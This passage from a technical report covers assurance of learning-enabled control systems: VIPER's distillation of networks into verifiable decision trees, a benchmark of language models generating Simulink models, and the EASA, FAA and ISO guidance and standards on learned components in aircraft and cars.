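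*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use language models and similar general-purpose systems. It proposes that the perception system build an explicit list of objects, positions and uncertainties, with "unknown" as a permitted value. A monitor could then evaluate "pedestrian within 30 metres" as a formula over that list, and slow the car when the answer is unknown. The paper acknowledges that errors in perception carry over into the list, and that perception alone cannot remove all the uncertainty.

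Finally, some situations have no safe backup. A flying aircraft cannot stop the way a taxiing one can. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the slow ownship turned as soon as the system allowed and still could not avoid the fast intruder. A monitor that intervened only at that point would have nothing useful to switch to. It would have to act earlier, which may require a longer sensor range, or the operators would have to keep the aircraft out of such situations.

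### Turning a network into a decision tree

A project can avoid running the network in the vehicle at all. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama developed a method called VIPER that copies a trained controller into a decision tree, a set of nested "if" tests with an action at the end of each path. As Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, explain, the method works like this:

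1. Run the network and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a decision tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree control the system, record the new states it gets into, and label each with the action the network would have taken.
4. Add these examples to the data, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake ends up in states that the network never visited, where it needs to know how to recover. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly. Each state s gets the weight

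V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network makes every later decision. The weight of a state is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a). Suppose reaching the destination is worth 100 points and a crash is worth 0. Twelve metres from an obstacle, the worst action leads to a crash, so the weight is 100 − 0 = 100. On an empty road, the worst action might lose one point, so the weight is 1. The training data then contain the dangerous state a hundred times as often, so the tree's limited number of tests go mainly to states where a wrong action loses the most reward.

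Bastani and colleagues tried this on simple games and simulated machines:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Performance | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs | 769 | Perfect | How far five chosen states can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | Perfect | The controller never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | Perfect | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear model |
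| Cart-pole, balancing | 3, with formulas at the ends | Perfect | The system settles from states near upright, in an approximate model |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 points (network: 4,189) | Nothing |

The weighting made the trees much smaller. An older method without it needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be.

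Checking the Atari tree's robustness took under three seconds for each state. For a comparable network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The tree's speed advantage has probably shrunk a great deal since 2018, because network verifiers have become much faster.

A more lasting advantage of the tree is that an engineer can repair it, as the simplified Pong game shows. An SMT solver found a counterexample showing that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues looked at the tree, found a region where it chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top to choose a safer one. They then ran the solver again and proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses. An engineer with a counterexample to φ₂ cannot repair an ACAS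 Xu network this way, because no single weight causes the fault.

The original network did not fail on that counterexample, so the copying had introduced the fault. A proof about the tree therefore applies only if the tree itself runs in the vehicle. The proof also covers only the properties someone specified. In the cart-pole balancing task, both the first tree and its network kept the pole up perfectly, yet neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional controller with a stability guarantee near the upright position instead.

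More recent work has moved towards producing readable controllers without a network to copy. In Cao and colleagues' study, for example, a language model wrote controllers as short formulas. Boniol and colleagues compressed the advice in the ACAS Xu tables exactly, using decision diagrams, which are closely related to trees. A program can compare these diagrams with the original tables, so nobody has to trust a training process.

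### Block diagrams written by AI

AI can also draw the diagram in place of an engineer. Engineers then use the AI system only during development, and the vehicle runs an ordinary controller. A person can review the blocks, link them to requirements, and run Design Verifier, as with a colleague's diagram. Nobody needs to trust the AI system if the checks are good enough, but the approach is worthwhile only if the diagrams are usually close to correct.

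*SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) presents an assistant for Simulink and a set of test tasks in which a language model must build, edit or answer questions about a Simulink model. Such tests mostly check whether a generated model runs and resembles a reference model. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models meet their engineering requirements. It gave six AI systems 101 written specifications from ten fields, including aircraft, cars, robots and batteries, and let them build and simulate models in Simulink. About six hidden simulations per task then tested each model under normal conditions, at its limits and with faults.

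| AI system | Delivered a model | Model runs | Has the required parts and signals | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 81% | 54% | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96% | 48% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30% | 14% | 6% | 1.6 |
| Reference models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

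Each model gets marks in up to six areas, such as accuracy and recovery from disturbances, and the evaluation combines them in a weighted geometric mean. With two equally weighted areas, marks of 100 and 25 give 50, and marks of 100 and 0 give 0. A score of 42.9 therefore does not mean that 43 percent of the models were correct. In the first run of the best system, 31 of the 101 tasks produced a model that scored at least 70, so an engineer who requests a model can expect a good first draft about three times in ten. The two leading AI models came out in April and May 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

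The results also show that a familiar-looking diagram gives a reviewer weak evidence that the model works. Experts judged that 39 of the best system's models closely followed the structure of the reference model, but seven of those scored zero. Two models with quite different structures scored above 80.

Simulation helped the AI system itself far more. Zhang and colleagues took ten tasks that Opus 4.8 did well, averaging 78.5, and repeated them without simulation. The system could still build and compile models, but its average score fell to 7.9. It evidently gets to a working model by running drafts and correcting the faults it finds. Counterexamples from Design Verifier might serve the same purpose for properties that a few simulations are unlikely to test, although SimuVerity did not measure this. Even a model with a perfect score has passed only about six simulations, so it would still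 need the same proofs and reviews as any other diagram.

### When the readable version is too big to read

A person can check VIPER's 31-node tree in a few minutes. With the 769-node tree, which has 385 leaves, an engineer can still follow any one decision from top to bottom, but cannot keep the whole tree in mind or see at a glance whether it meets a requirement. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says of VIPER that one can always list the tests that led to an action, but that a person could not work through a deep tree's computation unaided. The half-cheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, is far too large to work through by hand, and so are Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams, which take up as much as 3 MB per table.

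Part of the problem is that each test in a VIPER tree compares one quantity with one number. The rule "brake if less than v²/10 metres remain" fits on one line, but a tree of such tests can only approximate the curve with a staircase. For safety, the staircase must never fall below the curve. To stay within half a metre above it for speeds up to 30 m/s, the tree needs 180 steps and 719 nodes, in which a reader would have trouble recognising the formula. Programs that can multiply and add are much shorter, but products of signals are harder for some proof tools, including Design Verifier.

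A large decision tree is still useful for proofs, because a solver can check it without anyone understanding the whole tree. It is much less useful for traceability. If a braking requirement corresponds to 180 leaves, linking it to each one helps a reviewer little more than linking it to a layer of a neural network.

Diagrams can become unreadable without being especially large. Experts judged eight of the 31 high-scoring models in SimuVerity to be severely disordered, with overlapping blocks and lines that were hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues rearranged these eight without changing what they compute, which removed every overlap and reduced the density of line crossings by 23 to 85 percent. Software can tidy a messy layout, but a reviewer still has to work out why each block is there.

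## What aviation and automotive regulators ask of learned components

Engineers who want to run the network itself in an aircraft, with or without a monitor, have to convince an aviation authority that doing so is safe. Under DO-178C, engineers justify code by tracing it to requirements, but nobody can trace trained weights this way. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), conventional methods also assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

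The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) describes in some detail a replacement for the classical process, called learning assurance. Learning assurance is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, copes with new data and withstands disturbances. It applies only to the learned component, which consists of the network and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The classical process still applies to the rest of the aircraft.

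### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw classical development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from small tests to tests of the whole system. EASA's version has two low points, training and implementation, so it looks like a W. The developer first trains a model and verifies it, then turns it into a program for the aircraft and verifies that too. Judging by their purposes, the steps relate to the classical process like this:

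| Step | What the developer does | Relation to the classical process |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Writes safety, functional and interface requirements and defines the operational design domain (ODD) | Keeps requirements capture and review |
| Data | Sets quality requirements for the data, then collects, labels and checks it | Replaces low-level requirements |
| Training | Documents the architecture, loss function and results | Replaces design and coding by hand |
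| Verification of the trained model | Tests it against its requirements, on unseen data and with disturbed inputs | Keeps tests based on requirements, but replaces structural coverage with coverage of the ODD |
| Implementation | Converts the model into software or hardware for the aircraft | Keeps existing standards |
| Verification of the implemented model | Repeats the tests and shows that the conversion preserved the model's properties | Replaces the check that code complies with low-level requirements |
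| System verification | Checks every requirement on the learned component in the complete system | Keeps the classical method |

### Data in place of detailed requirements

The operational design domain (ODD) needs a range for each operating condition. For a camera, these conditions might include brightness and blur from vibration. The developer then states how accurate the data must be, how people should label it and how well it must represent the ODD. EASA also wants a record that traces each data set back to its source through every change. Even with this record, the developer can't tell which examples made the network behave as it does.

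One way to check for gaps is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each. If each of ACAS Xu's five inputs had ten ranges, there would be 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. Images are much harder, since nobody can list every possible background. MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA managed, looked for practical ways to meet such objectives and concluded that assessing completeness takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement in each case. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers get no further guidance on how to define the ODD.

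Developers need separate data for training, for choosing between models (the validation set) and for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any examples with the other two. If developers change the data or the training in response to poor test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the model.

### Putting a number on unseen data

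EASA also asks how much worse the network could do in service than in development. Let G be the gap between the error rate on N training examples and the error rate in operation. The developer has to show that

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

for a small gap ε and a small probability δ. A classical result gives, with probability 1 − δ,

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. Suppose d is 13,305, the number of weights and biases in one ACAS Xu network, although the true figure is probably higher. With δ = 0.05 and ten million training examples, the formula allows a gap of almost 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1.7 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

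The alternative is to bound the error rate using a large test set. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 independent test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Safety-related functions usually require much lower error rates. To show with the same confidence that a network errs on fewer than one input in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent test examples without an error.

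### Verifying the trained model

The developer has to check that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD, for example that sensor noise does not disrupt its output. Robustness tests cover adverse conditions such as snow or fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and inputs chosen to mislead the network.

EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters as evidence that the tests are complete. ACAS Xu has five inputs, which form ten pairs. If each input is divided into ten ranges, each pair has 100 combinations, for a total of 1,000. A few hundred tests could cover them all, since each test covers ten. Unlike neuron coverage, pairwise coverage measures quantities that appear in the requirements. But it can miss faults that need three conditions at once. The property φ₂ applies only when the intruder is distant and slow and the ownship is fast, and a test suite could cover every pair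 without combining all three.

EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but says that in current research they appear limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. That description is fair for camera images, but it was already too pessimistic for small controllers in 2024, because Katz and colleagues had proved ACAS Xu properties over large input regions in 2017.

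EASA and Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods together in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which reported in 2023. Its component is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing, to help maintenance staff decide when to replace it. Nobody can write a formula for the right answer, because the true remaining life is unknown until the bearing fails. The team therefore looked at properties that any sensible estimate should have:

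- Stability: a small disturbance in the inputs may change the estimate only slightly.
- Monotonicity: if the readings point to more damage, the estimate must not go up.

Network verifiers can prove such properties around chosen examples, which is the local kind of evidence EASA describes. These proofs don't show that the estimate is accurate, since a network that always output "100 hours" would pass. The example is also easier to verify than a controller, because the network's output does not feed back into its next input within seconds.

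### From the trained model to the aircraft

EASA relies on existing software and hardware guidance for the program itself, but says that graphics processors, which many networks run on, will need their own guidance. Converting a model can change its behaviour, for instance if the aircraft's processor stores weights with fewer digits. The developer has to list the properties that must survive the conversion, and EASA expects that showing that they do will need special techniques such as formal methods. The developer also does what is in effect back-to-back testing, running the original test data through the converted model and explaining any difference in performance.

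If an operator wants to use an approved function somewhere new, such as another airport, the developer has to collect data for the new conditions and repeat much of the verification. In operation, the system has to monitor whether its inputs are still within the ODD and record data for investigators.

### What EASA will not accept yet

EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only in components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It will accept networks trained without labels only at level D. Developers may not lower the assurance level of any part inside the learned component. The system also may not keep learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that learning must happen offline and that each update must go through a controlled, documented change process.

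The highest level still allowed is C, which normally applies to functions whose failure would be "major". The limit therefore protects passengers only if the severity of a failure is rated correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS "major", so on that rating alone a learned version of MCAS might have been eligible.

EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system helps a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions under the supervision of a person who can override it. At Level 3, it acts with limited or no human supervision. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. An unmanned aircraft that followed ACAS Xu's advice without human supervision would be Level 3.

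### Rules and standards in progress

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. Binding requirements are supposed to come from a rulemaking task that began with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but EASA (2026), an overview for a conference that September, lists only the first proposal.

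Industry is writing a more detailed standard through EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

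The FAA has set out principles and plans but no assurance method of its own. It wants to use existing aviation requirements where they are adequate and to start with low-risk applications. It also wants separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, and "learning" AI, which does. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the FAA does not predict when aircraft will adopt AI, whereas EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

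The two agencies also disagree about whether to describe AI in human terms. EASA describes some Level 2 systems as collaborating with the pilot towards a shared goal. The FAA rejects such terms and insists that AI cannot be a copilot, because treating software as a person blurs who is responsible for it. The FAA considers the designer responsible, unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else.

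The automotive standard ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a coding error. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may have no such fault, since the program computes exactly what its weights specify. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road Vehicles: Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It adds guidance on managing data sets, on monitoring after release, and on an assurance argument that brings the evidence together. ISO 26262 still applies to the ordinary hardware and software around the network. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO has to convert or withdraw it within six years.

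In December 2026, the documents stand as follows:

| Document | Status | Scope and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Excludes levels A and B, learning in service, reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft from 3 June 2026; EASA took comments until 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
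| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from 10 November 2025 | Covers Levels 1 and 2; leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | A separate study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in 2024 | Contains no finished assurance method; leaves out the ethics of AI |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Covers series-production road vehicles except mopeds |

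The most important gap in the existing guidance for control is reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. VIPER's original networks learned this way. The ACAS Xu networks fit the guidance better because they learned from a table of correct scores.

### Has anything been approved?

EASA says its first two concept papers already apply to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that the normal rules do not cover. It does not name any component that has passed. If an authority has approved a neural network for a safety-related function in an aircraft, the agencies' publications do not make clear the network's function or assurance level.

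The FAA mentions one learned function in an accepted standard, the risk models in ACAS X, which is the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The FAA describes these models as products of machine learning, but it uses the term loosely, since they are tables computed by dynamic programming. ACAS X is therefore a weak precedent for a neural network.

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a neural network before a car goes on sale.

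### Too weak or unworkable

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. The association has a point about the evidence, because a network could pass EASA's process without a proof that any property holds across its ODD, and tests alone can't rule out a rare failure.

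Taken literally, though, the demand for identical standards comes close to a ban on learned components because of how DO-178C treats traceability. The demand for transparency would also exclude an ACAS Xu network even if a verifier had proved every property anyone asked for. A ban would prevent the use of learned components on problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point to in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

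Developers, by contrast, worry that they cannot tell what would be enough to satisfy regulators. The FAA accepts that uncertainty about which methods are acceptable is a barrier to bringing products to market. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still calls for new standards and certification processes for AI. EASA warns that current technology may be unable to meet some of the agency's own objectives.

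The generalisation bound is one likely example. Another is EASA's request that developers who start from a purchased model identify and deactivate the functions the aircraft does not need. In a Stateflow chart, an engineer can delete the box for an unused mode. But a purchased vision network might recognise a thousand kinds of object when the aircraft needs only runways, and the same weights may help to recognise many of them. The developer can ignore the other 999 outputs, but cannot easily show that the weights behind them no longer affect the runway output.
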